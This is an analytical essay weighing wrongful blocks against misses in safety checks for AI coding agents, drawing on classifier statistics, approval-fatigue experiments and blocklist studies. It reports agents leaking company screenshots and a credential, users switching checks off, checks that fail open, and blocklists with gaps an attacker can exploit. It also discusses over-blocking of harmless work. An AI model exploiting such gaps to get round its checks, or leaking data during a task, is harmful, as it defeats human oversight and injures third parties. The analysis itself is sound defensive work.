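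The reason is that neither model could identify a patch that was safe enough. Half the patches failed, so the evidence had to lower a patch's chance of failure from 50% to below 9.1%. When the researchers reduced the second model's score to a warning or an all-clear, it gave an all-clear to 65% of the passing patches in the final test and to 45.5% of the failing ones. An all-clear therefore lowered the chance of failure only to 41%. To get below 9.1%, all-clears would have had to be more than 10 times as common among passing patches as among failing ones, but they were only 1.4 times as common. With detectors this weak, rejecting every patch was the correct decision at a 10:1 ratio, but that policy doesn't require a detector.

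When harm is rare, by contrast, a weak detector can be worse than none. Suppose again that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 10 wrongful blocks. Blocking the actions a check flags is then worthwhile only if the check is at least 100 times as likely to flag a harmful action as a harmless one. That ratio is about 208 for Anthropic's full system and about 11 for the filter, so using the filter alone would be worse than having no check.

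Kudum and colleagues also tried a simpler design, in which a single prompt states the costs and asks for both a probability and a decision. At 10:1, the four models' decisions cost between 1.4 and 3.7 per problem, so all of them did worse than rejecting everything. When the stated costs and threshold changed, the models' estimates for the same patch moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Much of this was ordinary variation between repeated calls, and for one model the researchers could not rule out that all of it was. But three of the four models gave lower chances of failure on average when the stated cost of failure rose. A Mistral model given an all-clear returned the threshold itself as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases.

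When code applied the same 10:1 threshold to estimates from a prompt with equal costs, the loss fell to between 1.0 and 1.13. This is a good reason to have the model estimate only the risk and to apply the costs in code. Anthropic mixes the two steps by instructing its filter to favour blocking, although the published rates show that the filter does lean towards blocking, as the company intended.

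In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model rate the risk of 125 actions by programming agents, most of them chosen to be difficult. Turan set the cost of allowing an action that should be blocked at 50, of allowing one that needs approval at 5, and of stopping a safe action at 1. The policy with the lowest cost sent almost every action to a person, partly because the model was weak at detecting risk and partly because Turan had labelled two thirds of the actions as needing approval or a block. Turan acknowledges that a smaller cost ratio would have given a less extreme result.

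Turan's study points to another problem with the formula. Three simulated reviewers, each a language model with different instructions, labelled the same 125 actions. The most permissive called 87 safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. If human reviewers disagree as much, p has no single correct value for many actions, however good the detector is.

### Fixed rules without a score

A fixed rule doesn't assign a probability of harm to each action, but its author can estimate one for the rule as a whole from a log of past actions, by taking the share of its matches that were harmful. Suppose a pattern matched 200 commands last month and 3 of them were harmful. Then p is 1.5%, and blocking on this pattern is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 66 times as bad as a wrongful block. An author who wants to widen the pattern can apply the same test to the additional commands it would match.

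Website firewalls already use width this way. The CRS project's *Paranoia Levels* describes four levels of a rule set that screens web traffic, each adding rules to the one below. Level 1 rarely raises a false alarm, while level 4 detects almost every attack but flags a lot of legitimate traffic. The project suggests level 1 where no personal data is involved, level 2 for names and addresses, and level 3 for banking data. This advice follows the threshold formula without using numbers, since rules that are wrong more often become worth adding as M rises.

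The site's owner can also run a higher level's rules without blocking anything, count the false alarms, and write exceptions before turning on blocking. Someone writing rules for agents could measure p for a new pattern the same way.

A set of rules can also produce a score. The CRS project's *Anomaly Scoring* describes a firewall that adds points for each rule a request matches, 5 for a critical rule and 2 for a minor one, and blocks the request if the total reaches 5. An owner can raise this limit to reduce wrongful blocks. The project advises against raising it permanently, because only one rule may cover a rare attack, and a single match would no longer be enough to block the attack.

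A rule can also warn the agent or ask a person instead of blocking the action. Suppose a wrongful block causes a loss of 1, a miss 100 and a mistaken warning 0.05, and the agent heeds half of the warnings about harmful actions. If p is the probability that the action is harmful, a warning has a lower average loss than doing nothing once p exceeds 0.1%, and a block has a lower average loss than a warning once p exceeds 1.9%. A rule whose matches are harmful 1% of the time should therefore warn. The same calculation applies to asking a person, using the loss from taking up their time and the chance that they recognise the harm.

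In practice, people who maintain rules tend to narrow them without any such calculation. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules that alert security staff to suspicious events in computer logs. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times to silence false alarms and removed them only 304 times. An estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force three years later. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a particular kind of attack, where a missed attack is likely to do more harm. They explain that whoever deals with the false alarms has a reason to add an exception, while removing one requires knowing why it was added, and nobody has that job.

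## Who pays for a wrongful block, and who pays for a miss?

The expected-loss formula adds up losses regardless of who bears them. An agent's mistakes can affect four parties: the user who gives it a task, the operator who configures it (often the user's employer), the vendor that supplies it, and third parties whose data or systems it touches. One person can be both user and operator.

| Party | Cost of a wrongful block | Cost of a miss | Control over the check |
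|---|---|---|---|
| User | Waits, retries or does the task by hand | Loses files, or has to answer for the damage | Can add exceptions or turn the check off, unless the operator prevents it |
| Operator | Pays for lost working time | Pays for repairs and perhaps compensation | Can set limits that users cannot change |
| Vendor | Receives complaints and may lose customers | May lose customers' trust | Chooses the default settings and the classifier |
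| Third parties | Wait longer for whatever the agent was working on | Lose data, privacy or a working service | None |

### A delayed deployment and a leaked file

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists production deployments, which put new code into a live service, among the actions that Claude Code's auto mode blocks by default. Suppose a developer asks the agent to repair an online shop's checkout page and expects it to release the repair too. The classifier blocks the release because the developer did not mention it. The developer then has to wait, and so do shoppers who cannot pay and do not know that the classifier exists.

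The developer can see and reverse this block, because Claude Code shows a notification and lists the action with an option to retry. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a message that specifically describes the blocked action also clears the block, unless the rule is unconditional. The displayed reason is usually just "Blocked by classifier", so the developer may have to guess what was missing. On an unattended run, the release doesn't happen, the agent carries on, and the developer may find out hours later.

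A miss can look like a success to the user. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes a case at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, where a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and posted screenshots there that showed a utility company's billing records.

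The developer got the evidence they wanted, and the utility company was the first to be harmed. The manufacturer's security team did not notice because the agent ran on the developer's laptop and outside the manufacturer's GitHub area. The images were still public when the Glow Labs researchers who discovered the leak contacted the manufacturer. The utility company had no say in the settings, whether a check had passed the upload or no check was running.

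Glow Labs found more than 13,000 such images from over 300 organisations. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method for reuse within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

Customers may depend on the operator to tell them about a miss. In November 2026 Together AI, which runs AI models for other companies, disclosed that its coding agent had published a credential. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an intruder used the credential to download samples of customers' prompts, mostly from four days in June and July.

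The people who can loosen a check tend to hear about wrongful blocks sooner than about misses. This pushes them to loosen it even where misses do more harm. Sigma rule maintainers worked under similar pressure.

### Who can stop a user from turning the check off

An operator can take some of these choices away from users. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes requirements that a company can impose on its employees' copies of Codex. The company can require automatic review of risky actions and forbid Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox that limits the files and networks an agent can reach. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI keeps its own staff's agents inside the sandbox. However, requirements that Codex fetches over the internet can fail open, meaning that Codex runs without them if the download fails and there is no valid saved copy.

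Anthropic likewise lets administrators remove bypass mode, which skips nearly all permission checks. Administrators have less control over auto mode's classifier. A developer can't delete the company's rules for it, but can add an exception that overrides any rule that isn't unconditional.

### How a noisy check can cause misses

One argument for accepting more misses is that users turn off checks that interrupt them too often, and a disabled check catches nothing. If users disable a check for a share d of harmful actions, and it misses a share m of the rest, the overall miss rate is

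d + (1 − d)m.

For Anthropic's fast filter m is 6.6%, and for its full system 17%. If users never disabled the full system but disabled the filter for about 11% of harmful actions, both would let through about 17% of those actions, because 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.066 is about 0.17. The filter makes about 21 times as many wrongful blocks as the full system, so it is plausible that users would disable it that often, but this is a guess.

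OpenAI relied on this argument when it designed its automatic code reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues put precision (the share of the reviewer's comments that are correct) ahead of recall (the share of real bugs that it finds). GPT-5 found many important bugs but also raised many false alarms when it had a default prompt and saw only the changed code. OpenAI gave the reviewer access to the whole codebase and trained it to make fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. Development teams can still use written instructions to ask for anything from only the most critical bugs to as many findings as possible.

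OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code. It accepts false alarms from the automatic checks used in training in order to catch as many mistakes as possible, whereas a deployed reviewer has to keep developers' trust.

Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and over 80% of reactions to them were positive. These figures suggest that the comments are useful, but they don't show that developers would have abandoned a noisier version. Accepting more misses to reduce noise is also easier to defend for a code reviewer than for a check on tool calls, because a person or a test can still find a bug that the reviewer missed, whereas a deletion that the check misses takes effect at once.

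Trębacz and colleagues report a similar reaction to Codex's approval prompts. In its default mode, Codex must ask before any step outside the sandbox, which can include an ordinary network request or a simple script. Some frustrated users switch to Full Access, and others write broad exceptions. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost any program an agent could write. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many users switched to Full Access, and their account accompanied the launch of automatic review, which OpenAI presents as the remedy.

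### Do the settings data show cause?

Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had loosened their checks by writing a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Roughly half of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any program, or nearly all of them did if Anthropic's percentages refer to all users. 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

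The figures establish that loosening is common, but not that wrongful blocks caused it, because they cover a single point in time and don't compare users who faced many interruptions with users who faced few. Claude Code asked the user by default at the time, so the data mostly concern prompts, which burden users less than blocks do.

Some of the loosening may also be reasonable. Anthropic recommends bypass mode for isolated environments, where an agent can do little damage, and some of the 25% may be sessions of that kind. The share of users with a rule could also rise without anyone becoming more annoyed, because a rule stays in the settings file until someone removes it.

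Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence on motives in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee, who sometimes goes straight to bypassing permissions, complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. Another said there were too many requests to go through. Both complaints support the causal argument.

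Other interviewees paid less attention because the agent worked in a sandbox, because it had done well before, or because a deadline was close. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 57.0% said they were more likely to do so if they trusted the tool or its vendor. The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so these shares may not hold for practitioners in general.

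Annoyance is probably one of several causes, and nobody has measured how much it contributes. A good test would randomly assign users to stricter or looser checks and count how many turn them off. Anthropic's August 2026 change of default allows a rougher test. If prompts were leading people to use bypass mode, use of that mode should have fallen after auto mode replaced most prompts. The June figures can't show whether it did, because Anthropic published them a week before the change.

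### The case for third parties

The opposing argument is that third parties never agreed to the risk. The utility company could not choose a stricter mode for the manufacturer's agent, and may not have known an agent was handling its records. A user who turns off a check saves time, but much of the possible harm falls on other people.

Suppose a wrongful block costs a developer $10, and a leak would cost the developer $500 and third parties $50,000. By the threshold formula, a developer who counts only their own losses should block an action when its chance of causing a leak exceeds 10/510, or about 2%. If the developer counts everyone's losses, the threshold is 10/50,510, or about 0.02%. An action with a 1% chance of causing a leak would go ahead under the first threshold but not under the second.

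Users do care about such harms. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email and other personal information. They may have been as concerned about their own data as about anyone else's.

The argument is a good reason not to let users' patience determine how well third parties are protected. But making every check stricter could also hurt third parties, because users may switch off a check that raises too many false alarms, and a wrongful block may delay a repair that third parties need. It would be better to apply strict rules only to actions that could harm third parties, and to stop users from overriding those rules.

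Existing products do some of this. Auto mode's block on sending code or secrets to outsiders is unconditional, but a user can lift its block on discarding uncommitted changes with an explicit instruction. In Codex, a user can approve a denied action for one retry, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Such rules protect third parties only if the operator has removed the modes that skip them.

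### Whose language do filters flag?

Wrongful blocks can also harm third parties, and may harm some groups more than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited two word lists and two classifiers that developers use to remove text before training a model. It also tested three guardrail models, which check the text going into or out of a finished model. The test material was English sentences from the web that mention people's gender or region of origin. The table gives the share of these sentences flagged by the three guardrails and by one of the word lists, which contains sexual vocabulary.

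| | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The largest gap was by region. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mention Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for the other regions combined. With a word list, the choice of words can determine which group is flagged more. The other list, made up of slurs, flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people (3.5% against 5.7%), because it contains no vocabulary associated with transgender people.

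The percentages are high partly because the comparison used only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't show how often these systems flag ordinary text. A higher rate for one group also doesn't prove that the filters wrongly flag sentences about that group more often. Those sentences might, for example, come from pornographic pages more often.

Two linguistics students separately judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This suggests that many of the flags were wrong, though the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students decided whether to remove each text, not whether an agent could safely read it. The averages also combine all groups, so they don't show which group mistaken flags affect most.

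The audit tested only text, so its results don't cover wrongful blocks on tool calls. They are more relevant to checks on what an agent reads. If an agent that sorts job applications used one of these guardrails, the guardrail might block some letters because they mention that the applicant is transgender. The applicants would not see the block and could not change the setting. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish word lists together with figures on how often the lists flag text about different groups. An operator could similarly measure the false-positive rate of an agent's guardrail for each group.

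## Does asking the user avoid the choice?

A guardrail that asks the user can still lead to wrongful blocks and misses, because the user may refuse a harmless action or approve a harmful one. Asking is therefore a third response, alongside blocking and allowing, with its own error rates, and every question takes up some of the user's time.

Let A be the cost of asking and h the share of harmful actions that the person catches. As before, p is the chance that an action is harmful, M the cost of a miss and B the cost of a wrongful block. Allowing the action costs pM on average. Asking costs A + p(1 − h)M, because the person still approves some harmful actions. Asking is cheaper than allowing when

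A < p × h × M.

Suppose each approval prompt takes 10 cents' worth of a developer's time and 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. If the developer catches every harmful action, asking saves money when a harmful action would cost more than $100. If the developer catches only 5% of them, that threshold rises to $2,000.

Asking must also have a lower expected loss than blocking, which has an expected loss of (1 − p)B. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for a question, 1 for a wrongful block and 100 for a miss, and the person never refuses a harmless action. The table gives the range of p in which asking has the lowest expected loss. The check should allow the action below that range and block it above. The bottom three rows use shares that Anthropic measured in an experiment with paid testers.

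| Share of harmful actions the person catches | Asking is cheapest when the chance of harm is |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% to 8.2% |
| 50% | 0.20% to 1.8% |
| 17% | 0.59% to 1.07% |
| 13.6% | 0.74% to 1.03% |
| 5% | never |

With these values, asking is never the best response unless the person catches at least about 10% of harmful actions. When a miss is much worse than a wrongful block, this minimum is roughly A/B. If the person also refuses a share r of harmless actions, then h − r, the share of harmful actions they catch minus r, has to exceed the minimum. Someone who refused 15% of prompts at random would catch 15% of harmful actions, but h − r would be zero because their answers wouldn't help tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

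### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

Anthropic published its experiment in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code on most plans. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

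The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction.

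| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

These counts suggest that if people reviewed only what the classifier allowed, they would catch 6 of the 116 harmful commands it missed, or about 5%. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful and each prompt costs 10 cents, that review pays off only if a miss costs more than about $17,500. If the system instead asked people about the commands the classifier would have blocked, and they answered as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 harmful ones. People would probably look harder at a command that came with a warning, but asking instead of blocking could still let many harmful commands through.

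The sample is large enough to estimate the testers' overall rate to within about two percentage points. The test conditions are a bigger concern. The testers weren't risking their own files, which may have made them careless. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, or more eager to finish the task. A developer on a real project also knows what they meant by a request such as "clean up old branches", but that knowledge is of little use in someone else's test environment.

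The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared.

Anthropic also had a product to defend and used the study to justify the new default. The comparison covers misses but not wrongful blocks, since Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused or how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

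Anthropic's data from real sessions, where users did have their own work at stake, supports the same conclusion. The company used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they did.

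The testers caught so little that people could do several times better in real work and still catch less than the classifier. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI agent security, accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection.

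When it introduced auto mode, Anthropic conceded that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The formula supports this advice even if people are poor reviewers. If a miss costs $1 million and 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, asking a person saves about $5.70 per prompt on average when that person catches only six more harmful commands in 1,053 than the classifier does.

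### Approval rates and larger decisions

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts when Anthropic introduced auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 announcement. Anthropic suggests that many users click through prompts without reading them, which it calls approval fatigue. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same problem at OpenAI and add that some users approve commands because they lack the expertise to understand them.

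A high approval rate doesn't show that people are inattentive. If 1 prompt in 1,000 concerns a harmful action, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The rise from 93% to 97% could reflect more fatigue, better agents or a different mix of commands.

Late in a session, the testers in the experiment refused about 5% of clearly dangerous commands, barely more than the 3% of all prompts that users refuse. The two figures come from different people doing different work, but if both applied to the same person, h − r would be about 2%, well below the 10% needed in the example above.

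Users are far less compliant when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, and reject 39% of plans. One explanation is that plans are rare and describe the work in terms the user can compare with the request. Another is that rejecting a plan is easy, since the option is labelled "No, keep planning" and Anthropic explains that the user can then tell the agent what to change. Many rejections may therefore be about how the software should be designed, so the 39% doesn't show how many harmful plans users would catch.

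Asking less often would probably help, but the experiment suggests it wouldn't be enough. Fatigue can explain why the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but they missed 83% even early in a session. Catching many more probably requires a different kind of question, such as whether the agent may delete a named customer database instead of whether it may run a line of code. The agent's plan is a promising place to ask such questions, but one approval can cover dozens of later commands and the agent may depart from the plan, so each tool call still needs a check.

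Designers can also raise p by asking only about actions that are more likely to be harmful. In Hermes's default mode, a second model reviews each command that matches a list of dangerous patterns. According to Nous Research, it approves low-risk commands, refuses clearly dangerous ones and asks the user about the rest. This follows the order in the table above, with questions only in the middle range.

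In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The automatic reviewer denied seven actions, and the agent then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask in three. At 10 cents a question, the cost of asking falls from $72 to 30 cents. The user also has more reason to pay attention to the three questions, because the reviewer has already refused those actions.

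Remembering past answers can also reduce prompts. Hermes can search a user's approvals from the last 90 days and propose permanent exceptions. It never proposes one for recursive deletion, writing directly to disks or several other kinds of destructive command, however often the user has approved them. This limit is sensible because a hundred approvals to delete an old build folder are no evidence that deleting another folder is safe.

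### When nobody answers

An approval prompt needs a default for when the user is away. Hermes's prompts expire after five minutes. The user can't reopen an expired prompt, but can send a new message asking for the action, which leads to a new prompt. Nous Research doesn't count the timeout as a denial, so the user can ask again without penalty.

Some sessions have no user to ask. By default, Hermes immediately refuses dangerous commands in scheduled jobs, in single-query runs that exit after one turn, and in most sessions that other programs start, so the agent has to find another way. An operator can switch any of these settings to "approve", but Hermes then approves all such commands except a few catastrophic ones and any that the operator has banned. To allow only one kind of command, the operator can add it to the permanent allowlist, which also applies when nobody is present. Hermes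 skips the check inside containers because they are isolated, so a destructive command there can't damage the host computer.

Claude Code's dontAsk mode, meant for automated work, refuses every action that would otherwise prompt the user. In unattended auto mode, repeated blocks originally ended the whole run. Anthropic now lets the agent keep working, although the blocked action still doesn't run. The change makes wrongful blocks less harmful, since one misjudged command can no longer end an overnight run. But it also removes a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful. OpenAI kept that safeguard in Codex, which interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

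OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer, lets the operator choose the direction of error. Its *Exec approvals* describes a fallback setting for when a command needs approval but no interface is available to ask. The operator can choose to refuse the command, apply an allowlist or allow everything, and OpenClaw refuses if the setting is omitted. In April 2026, however, OpenClaw described a different standard configuration for commands on the host computer, with approval prompts off and the fallback set to allow.

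### When the reviewer itself fails

An automatic reviewer can also fail to answer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex doesn't run an action if it can't build the reviewer's prompt, if the review session fails or if the answer is unreadable. It also doesn't run the action if the review times out, but it tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. An agent that mistook a timeout for a judgement might abandon a good approach.

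Vaughan, in *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*, describes an early version of the Codex reviewer in which an error in a cloud service left a review without an assessment, and Codex denied the request. OpenAI's developers fixed the cause of the error but kept the rule that a failed review means a denial. Vaughan advises companies to watch for denials without an assessment, since they can be an early sign of a technical fault.

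Claude Code's response depends on how the classifier fails. Anthropic's *Error reference* explains that if the classifier is overloaded, the action doesn't run and the agent can try again shortly. If the classifier's answer is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action. If the session has become too long for the classifier to read, a retry can't succeed because the session only gets longer, so Claude Code asks the user, or ends the run if it is unattended. File reads, searches and edits in the working folder don't go through the classifier, so the agent can continue with those during an outage.

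Asking the user as a fallback is closer to failing open than it looks. If users did no better than the testers, they would approve about six in seven dangerous commands. But users of auto mode see fewer prompts, so they may be less tired when one appears.

### The cost of failing closed or open

When a check gives no verdict, the designer has only the base rate to rely on. By the threshold formula, if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, failing closed (blocking the action) is cheaper only when a miss costs more than 999 times as much as a wrongful block. If a wrongful block leads to a 10-cent retry, a miss would have to cost more than about $100. If it ruins an overnight job worth $50, a miss would have to cost more than about $50,000.

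By this calculation, failing open would often be the better choice for everyday work. But the base rate of harm across all actions usually understates the risk in the actions that are reviewed. Codex and Claude Code both let most routine actions skip the reviewer, and those that remain are more likely to be harmful. An attack can raise that risk further, since anyone who can make a fail-open check break can switch it off.

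The length of the fault matters too. During a brief outage, an agent that fails closed can wait and retry, so a refusal does little harm. A long outage can stop all the work that needs review, and the harm grows with every hour. If the agent fails open, work continues normally and nobody may notice that the check is gone. For example, a mistyped path to a Claude Code hook can disable a check indefinitely. If the agent then takes 10,000 actions at the same base rate, about ten harmful ones go through unchecked.

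Failing closed makes a fault easier to notice only if the program reports it. Anthropic states that when the classifier's answer is unreadable, Claude Code denies the action without the usual notification or entry in the list of recent denials. A user who returns to unfinished work may therefore not learn that the classifier failed.

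## Which way should fixed rules on tool calls lean?

A fixed rule on tool calls should refuse a command outright only when missing a bad command would do serious harm or wrongly blocking a good one would do almost none. For most other risky commands, the rule should trigger a review or a warning. Many agents support this by keeping three lists.

### Three lists and their order

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for agents that run shell commands. The surrounding program first compares a command with a blocklist and refuses any match. If the command is on an allowlist, the program runs it without asking. Everything else goes to a reviewer, usually the user and sometimes a language model.

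An entry that is too broad blocks acceptable calls if it is on the blocklist and lets harmful ones through if it is on the allowlist. Some products also let users list commands that always need confirmation, and an entry that is too broad there makes the agent ask unnecessarily.

A command can match several lists at once, so the order in which an agent checks them matters. Anthropic's Claude Code checks refused commands first, then commands that need confirmation, then allowed commands. Docker's *Permissions* describes an agent that also starts with refused commands but checks allowed commands before those that need confirmation.

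Suppose a user sets one rule that allows every git command, one that requires confirmation for `git push`, and one that blocks `git push --force`. A push sends changes to a shared server, and a forced push can overwrite colleagues' changes there.

| Command | Matching lists | Claude Code | Docker's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git log` | Allow | Runs it | Runs it |
| `git push` | Allow, ask | Asks | Runs it |
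| `git push --force` | Allow, ask, refuse | Refuses | Refuses |

In Docker's order, the broad allow rule cancels the request for confirmation, and Docker tells users to narrow or remove that rule if they want to be asked. Claude Code's order is safer here because someone who wrote both rules probably wanted to be asked.

Putting refusals first also has a drawback. A Claude Code user who refuses all commands for Amazon's cloud service can't then allow the one that lists stored files without replacing the broad refusal with narrower ones. But they will notice this wrongful block the first time it happens, whereas an allow rule that overrode a refusal could go unnoticed until it did damage.

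Claude Code is also cautious with chained commands. It runs a chain without asking only if every part is allowed or merely reads data, and it blocks the whole chain if any part is refused. If an agent chains a test run to a forbidden push, the tests don't run either. This does little harm, because the agent can run the tests separately.

### How Hermes divides its rules

Hermes has more than three tiers, and Nous Research accepted different errors in each.

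The strictest tier refuses a few catastrophic commands, such as those that wipe the whole filesystem, format the disk the computer runs from or overwrite a physical disk. No setting overrides these refusals, including YOLO mode, which skips approval prompts. Nous Research accepted wrongful blocks here because the damage is irreversible. Few people want an agent to erase the computer it is running on, so a blocked command is also unusually likely to be a real mistake. Someone whose job includes wiping and reinstalling computers has to run these commands outside the agent.

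This tier also refuses commands that Hermes can't parse because of faulty quotation marks, such as an unclosed quote. A check that can't identify where an argument ends can't reliably determine what the command would do. These wrongful blocks do little harm, because the shell would normally reject such a command anyway and the agent can correct the quote and retry.

Claude Code asks the user when it can't fully parse a command. For its checker, asking is better than refusing, because the checker also can't handle some valid commands, including any over 10,000 characters, and refusing those would stop real work.

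Users can add their own rules for refusing tool calls, and these also apply in YOLO mode. Nous Research describes this as letting the agent do everything "except these specific things, ever". The list is empty by default, so Nous Research accepted that some harmful calls may get through for users who add no rules. Users who add them decide which harmless calls they risk blocking.

Those blocks can be surprising. One of Nous Research's sample patterns, `*curl*|*sh*`, is meant to stop an agent from downloading a script and running it immediately. The asterisks match any text, so the pattern also matches `curl https://example.com/orders.json | grep shipped`, because "shipped" contains "sh". This command is harmless and only downloads a list of orders and picks out the shipped ones. The user can fix the pattern, and the change takes effect at once.

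A longer list of patterns triggers a review. It includes recursive deletion, stopping system services and making files writable by everyone. Nous Research accepted many harmless matches because a match usually leads to a quick approval by a second model or a question to the user. Some patterns are narrow enough to avoid needless reviews. For example, the one for deleting database rows matches only commands that don't specify which rows to delete.

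Hermes skips the review list inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Nous Research accepted missing some dangerous commands there because the host computer is safe, although a mistaken deletion can still destroy work stored in the container. Commands the user has blocked stay blocked, which makes sense because a container doesn't protect a shared server from a forced push.

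### When a rule is deliberately too broad

Hermes blocks the commands that register background jobs on macOS, whatever the job is called and without inspecting the file that defines it. According to Nous Research, it therefore rejects even independent jobs that are not set to start when loaded. The rule allows many wrongful blocks because a miss could let an agent restart its own gateway, which could set off a loop of restarts.

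The user can't approve an exception, but can register the job from a separate shell outside the gateway. For someone who sets up one job a year, this takes a few minutes. But a user who wants an agent to manage such jobs every day can't have it do so from inside the gateway. Inspecting each job's definition might avoid some of these blocks, but it would make the rule more complicated and add new ways for it to be wrong.

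A related, narrower rule in Hermes blocks commands that would stop every Python process, because that would stop the gateway too, but it allows the agent to stop a background job that the agent started.

Nous Research has also softened a rule that was too strict. Hermes's file-editing tools used to block any change to the settings file for SSH, a program for connecting to other computers. They now allow a change if the user approves it, because the file contains no private keys and people edit it routinely. Approval is still required because these settings can make SSH run commands. The private keys remain off limits.

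Another rule stops the agent's web tools from fetching addresses on private networks, which often host internal services. Some local proxies give every website a placeholder address from a reserved range, so the rule blocks every fetch on computers that use them. Nous Research added a setting that exempts only the proxy's range and keeps real internal addresses blocked. Turning the rule off would also have restored web access, but exposed the internal services.

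### What blocklists leave out

Chen and Lin tested 1,709 real blocklists. Depending on the file operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the blocklists meant to block it did not block it fully.

How serious this is depends on what the list is for. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who knows the list and controls which commands the agent proposes. A list meant to catch honest mistakes mainly needs to cover the commands agents usually send. Anthropic says Claude Code's refusals serve this purpose and warns that they are not a security boundary. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* likewise says that its command patterns catch a cooperative agent's mistakes, and that only the operating system can contain a hostile agent.

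We can't tell from the study how many accidents these lists would miss, because Chen and Lin counted the commands available on a standard Linux system, not how often agents use them. They also inferred each list's purpose from the commands on it, but someone who blocked one deletion command may have wanted to prevent only the most common accident.

Chen and Lin give two reasons for the gaps. List authors don't know about less popular commands, and they deliberately leave out multi-purpose commands because those have harmless uses. To support the second reason, they report that commands able to perform several of the seven file operations they studied were gaps in a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one.

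This is weaker evidence than Chen and Lin suggest. They didn't interview any authors, and their way of counting favours the result. A command that performs three operations can count as a gap in lists aimed at any of the three, so it would tend to have a higher count even if every author had forgotten it.

Still, the explanation is plausible, and not blocking a multi-purpose command can be the right decision. If an agent uses a command 1,000 times a month and two of those uses are harmful, blocking it is worthwhile only if allowing a harmful use is more than 499 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The rule's author could try to match only the harmful uses, but Anthropic warns that patterns restricting a command's arguments are fragile.

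Completing the lists would also take a lot of work. Chen and Lin estimate that a list meant to block file reading would need another 217 commands on average. Adding commands that also have harmless uses would cause more wrongful blocks.

### Blocklists against allowlists

If an allowlist omits a harmless command, the agent asks about it or refuses to run it, so the user notices immediately and can add the command. A harmful command missing from a blocklist may run without anyone noticing until it does damage. Allowlists therefore produce errors that are easier to find and fix, but they cause more interruptions.

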